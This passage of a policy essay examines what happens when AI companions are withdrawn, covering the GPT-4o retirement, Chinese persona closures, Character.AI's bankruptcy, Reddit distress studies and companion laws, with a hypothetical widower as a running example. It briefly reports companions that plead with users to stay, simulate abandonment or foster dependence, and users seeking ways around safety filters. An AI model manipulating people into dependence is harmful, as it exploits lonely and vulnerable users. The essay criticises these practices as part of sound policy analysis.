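Moxie was a talking robot for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round collapsed. According to Do and colleagues, a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues found that the closure left families to deal with the technical problems and their children's distress. Embodied released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working.

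### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. ChatGPT kept running, but people who had grown fond of a persona running on GPT-4o now got replies from a different model. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used a protest hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed reliance on it for work or other tasks, and some expressed both. Even among these protest posts, two-thirds expressed neither. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not having a chance to say goodbye.

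Lai also found that posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make a claim about users' rights (27.7%, compared with 14.9%), but not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal. The link with rights is partly circular, since anyone who complains about losing a choice is likely to say that they should have had one. Still, it suggests that being forced is a grievance separate from the loss. The widower might resent a cap he had no say in, even if he could manage well enough without Nell.

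In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, and the protests resumed. Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

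GPT-5-mini was one of the smaller models of its generation, so paying users probably often got a different replacement. An AI judge may also miss what people valued in GPT-4o. But if the scores are roughly right, a replacement can be just as kind as the original and still feel like a stranger. The widower might still feel the loss of Nell even if he were given an equally good companion.

The test also provided a reason to retire the old model. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for detecting a crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. (GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsafe advice.) A deployer that promises never to change a companion's model might therefore have to leave such faults in place.

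### The July 2026 closures in China

In July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed the personas that users had built. Notices had appeared by 4 July, and the last closure came on 15 July, the day new national rules on humanlike AI took effect. The timing alone does not prove that the rules forced the closures. Other companion apps, including Maoxiang and Xingye, stayed open with restrictions.

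In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people reacted on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They analysed 89 posts with 3,430 comments and replies, published between April and August. To protect people's privacy, they paraphrased what users wrote.

Many users tried to move their companions to another service by copying over chat histories and character descriptions, then tested whether the result remembered them. Some were satisfied, including one who could still talk naturally with the companion and found that it remembered details from earlier conversations. For another, the companion's manner changed so much that it felt like losing a lover a second time. A user who had talked to the same companion for almost three years thought that a copy with its memories and character would not be the same companion.

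People judged whether a companion was "still him" by several things together. It had to bring up their shared past at the right moments, not just store it, and it had to use familiar words and show the same sort of attention. App features mattered too. A companion that used to message first seemed less present on a service where it could only reply.

Some people kept the old account open in case the companion came back, some said goodbye, and some cancelled their subscriptions. What people could do also depended on their equipment and skill. When one person suggested rebuilding a companion on a home computer, another replied that they didn't own one. The widower, who reaches Nell by telephone, would need someone else to do all of this.

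These discussions show what people did, but they can't be used to estimate how many people did it. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban. Yuan and colleagues sampled 120 posts, but 31 had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions. Those 31 included 14 of the 34 posts written after the closures, so less is known about how people felt by August.

### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

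In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day, making this one of the few cases where a company tapered use before stopping it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who considered the ban much needed, report that some users still called the experience "absolute hell".

A year later, the company's adult users also risked losing access. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Users could still chat and export their data. On 4 November the court approved the bidding rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

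Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.ai with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s would not go to the buyer.

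As of 5 December 2026, the sale was not final. State regulators opposed it, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. So people with a companion on Character.AI had spent almost eight weeks not knowing whether it would last until the new year.

If the court approves the sale, most of these relationships will outlive the company that hosted them. The same could happen to Nell. Her supplier could fail, a buyer could take over, and the widower could ring after supper as usual without noticing the change. But a company he had never heard of would then have the notes from two years of his calls.

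### What changed on Reddit

Do and colleagues could measure reactions to 19 of their 30 disruptions. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, from the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. They used software to classify whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, and a word list to score the language of grief. To account for changes unrelated to companions, they used posts from communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

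Leaving out those adjustments, their model is:

y(t) = a + bt + D × (θ + ψt)

Here t is the number of days since the event, and D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. θ is the jump on the first day, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. For the five classified expressions, y is the log odds that a post contains the expression, so a θ of 0.0966 for anxiety multiplies the odds by e^0.0966, or about 1.10.

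| Expression in posts | Immediate change in odds, average event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

Emotional intensity in the language of grief also rose, by 0.23 standard deviations, though the interval around this estimate includes zero as well. Loneliness and depression showed no reliable change for an average event.

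These effects are modest. If 2% of posts in a community had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%, or two more posts per thousand. But even a small real increase in suicidal thinking would be serious, and the average effect can be small even if some people reacted badly.

The researchers classed an event as high in "relational discontinuity" if it removed or severely restricted something that people used to keep the relationship going. All 11 withdrawals qualified, but so did new limits on what a companion could talk about. High-discontinuity events were followed by a 46% larger jump in the odds of suicidal expression than milder events (interval 10% to 91%) and a 35% larger jump in loneliness (3% to 77%).

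Loneliness rose 49% more (uncertainty interval 7% to 108%) after events without transition support than after events with it. Support meant at least one of an export tool, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell or a link to mental-health help, so the result doesn't show which of these helps.

Dividing the size of a jump by its daily decline roughly estimates how long it lasted. The jump in stress would take about 15 days to disappear (0.0560 / 0.0038), although the rate of decline is uncertain. The extra loneliness after unsupported endings would take about 10 days (0.4001 / 0.0384). The researchers found no reliable decline in suicidal expression, and they stopped counting after two weeks.

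A fall in distressed posts may also mean that distressed people had stopped posting. The share of anxious posts can rise without anybody becoming more anxious, because a closure brings worried users into a forum and gives contented ones less to say. The classifiers rely on short sequences of words, so they may misclassify posts in a community that talks about companions being killed.

All the studies of users' posts over-represent the most attached people, since someone who deletes the app without much regret has little reason to write about it. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. When a disruption left the AI accessible, Do and colleagues included it only if there was evidence that users had complained. These studies are good evidence that withdrawal can hurt some people badly, but a care home can't use them to estimate what share of its residents would be hurt.

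### Ambiguous loss

The cases differed in how much warning people had and what they had left afterwards.

| Case | What users lost | Warning | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Erotic role-play | None | The same companion, changed |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | About a week | No help from the company |
| Moxie | The service behind the robot | Some | The robot, with software to run its basic functions |
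| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model | Little or none | The same account with a new model, then the old model again |
| Character.AI under-18s, 2025 | Open-ended chat | About a month | Other parts of the app |
| Doubao, July 2026 | User-built personas | At least 11 days | Chat histories, which users could read until 15 October |
| Qwen, July 2026 | User-built personas | At least 6 days for some, at least 11 for others | Whatever users had copied or exported in time |

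In most of these cases, something that looked or sounded like the companion was still there. The psychologist Pauline Boss uses the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss that people can neither confirm nor rule out. For example, a soldier missing in action may still be alive, and a wife with advanced dementia is in the room but may not know her husband. Relatives find such losses hard to grieve because they can't be sure that anything has ended.

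Poonsiriwong and colleagues used this idea to explain what they found in about 800 Reddit posts about losing a companion. People who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it by reloading old chats, moving to other platforms or looking for ways around safety filters. One user had archived letters and conversations and kept loading them into the system, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

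Many of these users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. When the companion began to answer differently, they concluded that the real one was intact but trapped, a belief that is likely to lead someone to attempt a rescue.

By this reasoning, a reset could be the cruellest way to apply a cap. The widower would hear Nell's voice every evening and might spend the calls trying to remind her about his wife. Blocking her memories would be gentler than deleting them if the deployer meant to restore them, but blocking them permanently would be worse, because he would have good reason to keep asking. Rotation to Tom is less ambiguous, provided that Tom doesn't sound like Nell or talk as if he had been there, and a planned ending is the least ambiguous.

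The deployer would also have to keep to the deadline it sets. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back within days, so people who protested in 2026 had some reason to hope that the company would back down again. Freud warned that a patient will not believe a second deadline, and the same seems to be true of a company's users.

However, the link between seeing a loss as final and moving on may be weaker than it looks. People who want help with a repair post to ask for it, and say in the same post that they think a repair is possible. Those who have accepted the loss have less to ask and may leave the forum. The researchers acknowledge that a post's purpose affects what it reveals about the writer's beliefs.

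Other people's reactions can also make a loss harder. Disenfranchised grief, a term from the sociologist Kenneth Doka, is grief that others don't regard as legitimate. If a care assistant tells the widower that Nell was only a computer, he may stop talking about her but still miss her just as much.

### Choosing the ending, and keeping something from it

People who ended the relationship themselves usually seemed to get over it more easily. Before leaving a companion, one user agreed with a second, non-romantic AI not to go back, send a last message or find a replacement. Another had realised through talking to a companion that they were transgender. They ended the relationship to live more fully offline, and said it hurt.

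Such posts were uncommon, and people who choose to leave are probably more ready for it than people who have no choice, so the posts don't prove that choice itself makes the loss easier. But it would take little effort for a care home to give the widower what choice it can. If the calls must end, he could pick the week, decide who sits with him during the last call, and say what should happen to Nell's notes.

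It is less clear whether he should be able to keep her in some form. The Reddit analysis linked exports and similar help to less loneliness in the first fortnight. But while archives comfort some people, others spend months using them in failed attempts to restore the AI. Both findings could be right, since two weeks is too short to see anyone get stuck. A printed book of his favourite conversations might be safer than a file that his daughter could load into another chatbot, because a book is plainly a record of something that is over. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats.

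### How much notice?

Do and colleagues found no reliable difference in the immediate reaction between events that companies had explained in advance and events that they had not. But the odds of depression afterwards rose 1.4% a day faster where communication was poor, though that estimate is uncertain.

Their method may have hidden a benefit. They assigned each event a single date, so when a company announced a closure in advance, any grief at the announcement could fall in the "before" period. They also counted Soulmate's one week as adequate notice, though that is hardly enough time to find other company, even if it may be enough to save some chats.

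An experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, is more encouraging. The researchers warned some people before ending an immersive interaction with an AI, but not others. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was larger among people who were more attached. But their relationship with the AI existed only for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about how much warning someone needs after two years with an AI.

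More notice is not always better. A widower who learns in January that Nell will stop in June has time to get to know a new visitor, but he also has five months to dread the loss. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness rose mainly in the last week. It might therefore be better to tell him the rule at the start and begin practical preparations a month or two before the date, with new company already in place by then.

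### A companion with a life cycle

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose telling users from the beginning that the companion will end, so the ending should not surprise them. Their prototype is a small cloud with a life cycle built into its design. They chose a cloud because everyone knows that clouds form and disperse, and because a cloud is less likely than a human face to attract romantic attachment.

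When the user makes progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app suggests it may be time to finish. Later the cloud raises the subject itself, describing the relationship as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end". It tells the user that the skills they have practised "leave with you, not with me". A shared ritual follows, in which the experience is treated as meaningful but the user is also told that the companion was not real. Finally, the app lists the user's achievements, such as friendships kept up and conversations started.

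To help with what comes next, other screens in the app might suggest contacting an old friend and offer a place to write the message. If the user wants to rehearse a conversation, the app clearly labels the role-play and keeps an exit button on the screen, so that the user doesn't become attached to a fictional character.

This is not quite a tenure cap, because the cloud's farewell depends on the user's progress as well as on its limited life, much like therapy that stops when the client is ready. The designs also seem meant for younger people, with examples about classmates and internships. The widower has the social skills but too few people to have supper with, and practising with a cloud won't bring back his wife or make his daughter live nearer. The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes users have somewhere to go, which may not be true for everyone.

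They have not tested the designs, which they present as material for discussion, and they say future studies should look for unintended effects as well as benefits. Kim's experiment supports giving a warning, but it doesn't test a life cycle, a ritual or a list of achievements. A supplier that has to close anyway could find out more by offering different forms of farewell to randomly chosen groups and asking how they were doing three months later. Such a study wouldn't take a companion from anyone who might have kept it.

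The same paper recommends running the old and new versions side by side for a while when a model changes. The widower could then try the new Nell on Tuesdays and go back to the familiar one on Wednesdays. If he disliked the new one, the home would find out before the old one was withdrawn.

### Does grief show that the bond went on too long?

Supporters of a cap might argue from these same cases that if people mourn a chatbot as they would a partner, it was a mistake to let the bond grow for so long, and ending it earlier would have hurt less.

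Grief shows that somebody was attached, but not that the attachment was bad for them. The widower grieved for his wife, and nobody would conclude that the marriage should have been shorter. Sometimes, though, the relationship was a problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who uninstalled a role-play app because he was spending more and more time in its world, and who felt broken afterwards. He may well have been right to stop, but his grief looks much like that of people who had lost something good for them. Since a deployer can't use grief to tell the two apart, it has to look at how the person was living while they still used the AI, such as whether the widower still went to the common room.

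These studies of AI withdrawal also don't show that shorter relationships hurt less to lose, because none of them compared people by how long they had known the AI. The idea is plausible, and American patients did suffer more when they lost a doctor they had known for longer. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so people who mourned it in August 2025 had known it for 15 months at most, and a two-year cap would not have spared any of them.

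A cap also creates endings. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has a 10% chance each year of closing or withdrawing its companion. If the widower keeps ringing for ten years and finds a new companion after each loss, he can expect about one forced ending. A two-year cap would add about four planned ones, and suppliers could still fail in between. He would be better off overall only if a planned ending hurt very little or the shorter relationships made a sudden closure much easier to bear.

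The objection is more convincing when it is aimed at the deployer. A company that designs a companion to be loved, knowing the company may run out of money, exposes people to a loss they may not have thought about. It can reduce that risk without capping how long an instance stays with someone. It can make the companion less clingy, tell people at the start that the service may end, and set aside enough money to run it for a few months after announcing a closure. A care home could ask for those months of service and a readable copy of each resident's notes in its contract before it lets anyone meet Nell.

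## What limits do laws and companies set now?

Lawmakers in China and in twelve American states have passed rules for AI companions, and the European Commission has proposed rules for companions that children can use. None of these rules appears to cap how long one AI instance can stay with one person.

These laws use lasting relationships to decide which products to regulate. China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exempt customer service and work assistants that don't. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that most of the twelve American laws cover only chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations. *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), a commentary in China's *Legal Daily* (法治日报), explains why such relationships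 might need their own rules. A companion with long-term memory accumulates a user's preferences and emotional weak points, which makes it better at its job but also better at manipulation. A regulator who checks replies one at a time is unlikely to notice this.

Most of these laws would therefore probably cover Nell. Their time limits apply mainly to the length of a session and the age of a memory, rather than to how long one instance stays with a person.

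### Reminders after two or three hours

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, came into force on 15 July. They require providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, but commentators disagree about which users must receive the reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists it among the duties that apply when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* interprets the requirement as applying to all users.

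The wording of the Measures supports the broader reading. In シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, the second paragraph of Article 18 has two sentences. The first requires a provider that finds a user becoming excessively dependent to display a prominent reminder that an AI wrote the replies. The second requires a reminder about time whenever anyone's continuous use passes another two hours, with no condition about dependence. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, gives the same requirement in Chinese, also without that condition. Latham & Watkins seem to have applied the first sentence's condition to the second.

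According to Just Security, California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break.

Neither reminder ends the session, and the widower would never hear either one. His calls with Nell last about forty minutes, so none has reached two hours, though together they total some 490 hours. Someone else could make four calls a day of 1 hour 59 minutes each, nearly eight hours in all, and never hear the Chinese reminder, if hanging up counts as a break. The Measures do not define continuous use, so each provider has to decide how long a break must be to restart the count.

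Limits on hours per day are rarer and mostly apply to children. In China, providers must offer a mode for minors with a time-limit setting, but Article 14 does not specify a number of hours. 钟 reports that some platforms don't let minors log in between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In 2025, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day for a few weeks before it stopped their open-ended chats.

### Do reminders change how people use AI?

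Some companies remind adults about their chatbot use without being legally required to. ChatGPT interrupts long sessions with the message "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you're using it too much* describes a feature Anthropic has tested that helps people review how they have used its chatbot, Claude, and may prompt them to use it less. Such a review could reveal a pattern that no single session shows, like a call every evening for two years.

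It is unclear whether any of these reminders work. On the day China's rules came into force, Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the effect of the rules' warnings, time limits and crisis alerts was still unknown (*AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, 2026).

A provider could find out a good deal from its own records. For each minute t, it could calculate how likely a session is to end:

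h(t) = (sessions that end during minute t) / (sessions still going when minute t begins)

If the two-hour reminder works, the share of remaining sessions that end each minute (h) should jump just after minute 120, because people who have talked for 119 minutes are otherwise much like people who have talked for 121. Suppose 10,000 sessions reach two hours, and about 1% of remaining sessions normally end each minute. The provider would then expect about 100 to end in the minute after the reminder. If 400 end, the reminder probably ended about 300 of them.

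But those 300 people might start again ten minutes later. To see whether the reminder reduces use over a week or a month, the provider would need to compare them with people who received no reminder. Providers that comply with China's rule have no such group. An American company that reminds adults voluntarily could create one by switching off the reminders for a random half of its adult users.

Chinese regulators will receive data on users' ages and how long they use a service, because Article 23 requires providers to cover both in their safety assessments. Providers must carry out these assessments when they launch a service and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. But Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so a provider could report that sessions were getting shorter without asking whether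 anyone felt unable to stop.

Shorter sessions would not necessarily weaken attachment either. The two-hour reminder only tells users how long they have been talking, which many presumably already know. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Regulators also have to look at whether the product is designed to keep people talking and make them more dependent, for example by pleading with users to stay after giving them the reminder.

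### New York's twelve-hour memory

New York has instead limited what an AI may remember about someone. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. One is using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the AI acquired from the user "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

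The end of the session will usually come before the twelve-hour limit. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot at four o'clock that she has been crying, closes the chat at five and opens another at six. The chatbot is not allowed to use what she told it, although only two hours have passed. The twelve-hour limit matters when a session has no clear end, as in an app that keeps everything in one thread. Brinsa notes that the law does not define a session, so without the twelve-hour limit an operator might have been able to treat a whole year as one session.

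For personal matters, the effect is close to a reset after every conversation. The operator may still store the information, because the clause restricts only its use. A chatbot could also remember something impersonal, such as which chapter of a textbook the girl had reached.

The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* presented the bill's memory rule as one of several restrictions on how chatbots form emotional connections with minors. The other restrictions may matter more, because in trials with adults, a warm manner increased attachment much more than memory did. S9051B also restricts warmth by barring the AI from suggesting that it has human emotions, implying that it has a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, or asking about the user's feelings unprompted.

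The law is meant to protect minors, but it also affects adults. An operator may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so adults get the children's version until then.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an employers' group's statement opposing an earlier version of the bill, objected that this contradicts the definition of a covered minor, which requires the operator to have actual knowledge of the user's age. The final text has the same tension. An operator can satisfy both provisions only by checking every user's age, so the actual-knowledge standard gives it little protection.

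If the widower lived in New York, Nell could lose access to most of her memories on New Year's Day. The law places the duty on whoever provides the AI to the user, which could well be the care home. If the state has not yet issued detailed age-checking rules, the home would need a reasonable method of its own. It couldn't rely on the widower telling Nell his age, because under the law a user's word is enough only when the user claims to be a minor. The date of birth in his care record would presumably be enough, but the bill does not deal with care homes.

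If nobody had checked by 1 January, a law written for teenagers would bar Nell from asking after his knee or his daughter unless he had mentioned them during that evening's call. She would also have to avoid suggesting that they were friends.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The law covers features that behave in the listed ways "at any point" during an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, an organisation that studies privacy policy, finds it unclear whether one unexpected reply could make an operator liable. It gives the example of a chatbot telling a child it is proud of them for sharing something, which could be encouragement or illegal flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the vague wording could lead companies to restrict homework help and raises concerns about free speech.

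### A child with a peanut allergy

The Future of Privacy Forum also gives an example in which forgetting could be dangerous. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks it about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

Small changes to the example show which part of the rule causes the problem.

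| How the chatbot could know about the allergy | May it use this when the child asks about the bar? |
|---|---|
| The child mentioned it ten minutes ago in the same session | Yes |
| The child mentioned it 13 hours ago in a session that is still open | No |
| The child mentioned it yesterday in another session | No |
| The child mentions it again today | Yes |
| A parent entered it in the child's profile | Apparently yes, because the information did not come from the user |

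A chatbot that has forgotten the allergy can still warn every child that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous for anyone allergic to them. That makes the example less alarming than it seems, although a child may ignore a general warning. The parent's profile is a better safeguard, like the half-page of facts that staff could write with the widower when he moves in.

General warnings are less useful when a question seems harmless without its history, as when a teenager who has talked about suicide asks about pills a few days later. Read literally, New York's bill would stop a chatbot from using a safety summary like OpenAI's to connect the two conversations, because the summary contains information about her mental health from an earlier session and the bill has no exception for safety.

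An older New York law, which S9051B leaves in force, requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It is unclear whether that duty would permit a chatbot to use what the teenager said in the earlier session. The attorney general can issue regulations, and this question would be a sensible place to start.

The Business Council called the twelve-hour limit arbitrary, but most sessions end well before twelve hours, so a limit of six or 24 hours would usually have the same effect. The group's objection about accessibility is stronger. A boy who tells the chatbot that a disability makes long sentences hard for him to read might have to explain this again the next day before it shortens its sentences.

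Legislators responded to some of the criticism. The final text keeps the memory limit but leaves out two other provisions the Business Council had objected to, a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and a right for individuals to sue.

### Europe's exception for safety

The European Commission published its proposed KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the Act would by default bar AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety. That exception could let a chatbot remember a minor's allergy, for example. The Commission is concerned that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

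The exception would presumably allow the chatbot to warn about the peanuts and to connect the teenager's question about tablets with what she said before. But a company cannot know which remarks will matter later, so to use the exception it may have to store a great deal and decide before each reply whether safety justifies using any of it. A rule like this limits how well the chatbot appears to know a child, but it does less to protect the child's privacy, because the company's records could be almost as full as before.

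The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and national governments may change it.

### Rules about the AI's manner

The KIDS Act would also require chatbot providers to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. No single reply is obviously harmful, but over several months they could teach the child to turn to the companion before anyone else.

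This wording addresses the harm that supporters of a tenure cap fear more directly than any time limit does. But it is difficult to apply, because a provider has to predict dependence before it happens, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is a serious gap because a test before launch can't last two years, so monitoring is the only practical way to discover what happens in a user's third year.

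China already has a similar rule that protects adults. Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users so much that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 bars them from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. If the widower lived in China and Nell discouraged him from ringing his daughter, these articles would apply to her provider no matter how short the calls were.

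China's rules do not specify how much pandering is too much. The commentary in 法治日报 describes translating such duties into measurable technical standards as an unsolved problem. Xue also finds the basic category unclear, since people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction. The rules therefore do not quantify the dependence that might harm the widower, though they set a precise number for reminders that he will never hear.

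Xue attributes the closure of user-built personas on Doubao and Qwen to the cost of complying and the difficulty of judging the legal risk. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the closures were closely connected with the personas' long-term memory and fixed characters, the two features that make Nell last (*热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 崔, 2026). An unclear limit on dependence can therefore end relationships with less warning than a clear limit on how long an instance can stay with one person.

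American states have mostly avoided regulating adults' attachment to AI. Tobey and colleagues find that all twelve state laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. All but Rhode Island's law and New York's earlier one also give minors extra protection, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards for frequent use, and emotional manipulation or dependence. In the European Union, the AI Act's duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

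The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. They differ in how much they demand. Connecticut forbids a provider from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. A care home might usefully adopt the same requirement.

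Just Security reports that Oregon and Washington also restrict chatbot messages that simulate abandonment, such as expressions of hurt when someone leaves, but only for minors. Those provisions would not protect the widower if Nell told him that she would be lonely without him. Older people who no longer have someone to look after may be especially susceptible to such messages, so there seems to be little reason to limit the protection to minors.

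California has since added SB 1119, which Brinsa describes as requiring operators to take reasonable measures against harmful chatbot behaviour, assess risks and undergo independent audits. A company accused of breaking it can point to what it did to prevent the harm, whereas liability under New York's law depends on what the chatbot did. If a companion sends one person thousands of replies, even a very low error rate would produce some violations in New York, but a company with that rate might have met California's standard.

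### Limits based on age

The only rules that end relationships with an AI outright depend on the user's age. China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, and requires a parent's or guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other human-like services. Character.AI chose to stop open-ended chat for all users under 18, regardless of how long they had known a character.

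China's minor mode must also let a parent or guardian block a particular character. This is the closest the Measures come to limiting how long one instance stays with one person, since a parent could decide that a child had spent long enough with a character and block it without blocking the rest of the app. Unlike a fixed end date, this lets the parent decide based on how the child is doing. The Measures don't give the adult children of elderly users a similar power.

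Age limits depend on knowing who is a child. EVE and MoMood, two Chinese companion apps, now ask users who say they are adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact, according to 钟. Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, was less strict. Its July 2026 privacy policy, which Just Security examined, said only that the app "may" verify a user's age. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four personas, all tutors or homework helpers, but a child can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's identity number.

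ChatGPT instead estimates users' ages and may move someone it judges to be under 18 to a version that restricts sexual or romantic role-play. If the estimate is wrong, an adult could find that a familiar companion had suddenly become much more reserved. That would feel like a change of personality, even though the company was only trying to protect children.

### Leaving a companion, and losing one

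China's Measures also regulate how a relationship ends. Under Article 19, a provider must offer an easy way to leave, and must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. It may not keep the conversation going to stop the user from leaving. These rules would outlaw some of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas found on five companion platforms. They would also suit the widower, who uses Nell by telephone and could leave by asking aloud.

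If the provider closes the service, Article 20 requires it to tell users beforehand or, when that is impossible, to publish a notice promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period, so the ten or so days that Doubao's users received would apparently be enough, and two days might be as well.

Article 16 also gives users the right to copy and delete their chat histories. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some control over memory as a product feature, but Chinese law requires companion providers to offer these options. Article 15 requires providers to give older users guidance, clear warnings about risks and prompt answers to requests for help. A provider could reasonably take that to include helping someone like the widower save his conversations before a closure, although the article does not mention it.

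These duties fall well short of what a clinician owes a patient, since Article 20 requires notice but no referral or transfer. The penalties are also modest. A provider that refuses to correct a violation may have to stop the service and pay up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000, according to Latham & Watkins), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered. An order to stop the service would not deter a company that is closing anyway.

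A tenure cap might not trigger the duty to give notice. Article 20 applies when a provider stops offering its service, and a provider with a two-year cap would still offer it to everyone who had not yet reached two years. If a Chinese care home ended the widower's calls under such a cap, he could argue that the service had stopped for him, but the article is unclear on whether that would count.

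## Who should decide, and should the answer depend on the user?

No law sets how long the widower may keep Nell, so the deployer decides by default and can end the calls without anyone else's agreement. But the widower, his family, his clinicians, the model's developer and the regulator could all claim a say. Each knows things the others don't, and each could get the answer wrong for different reasons.

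### What each party knows and wants

The widower knows what the calls are like and what his evenings were like before them. He can hang up, and some software would let him delete what Nell remembers. He probably doesn't know how much the supplier has stored about him, or whether anyone designed Nell to keep him on the line. His fondness for her may also make it hard to judge whether the calls are good for him.

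His daughter knew him before Nell did, so if he used to ring her on Sundays and has stopped, she will notice before anyone else. But she has no power over the calls while he can decide for himself. She may want Nell gone because he talks about Nell more than about his grandchildren, or want Nell to stay because the calls ease her guilt about not visiting. If he loses the ability to decide, she may become his legal proxy, with authority to choose for him, and she may also be paying the bill.

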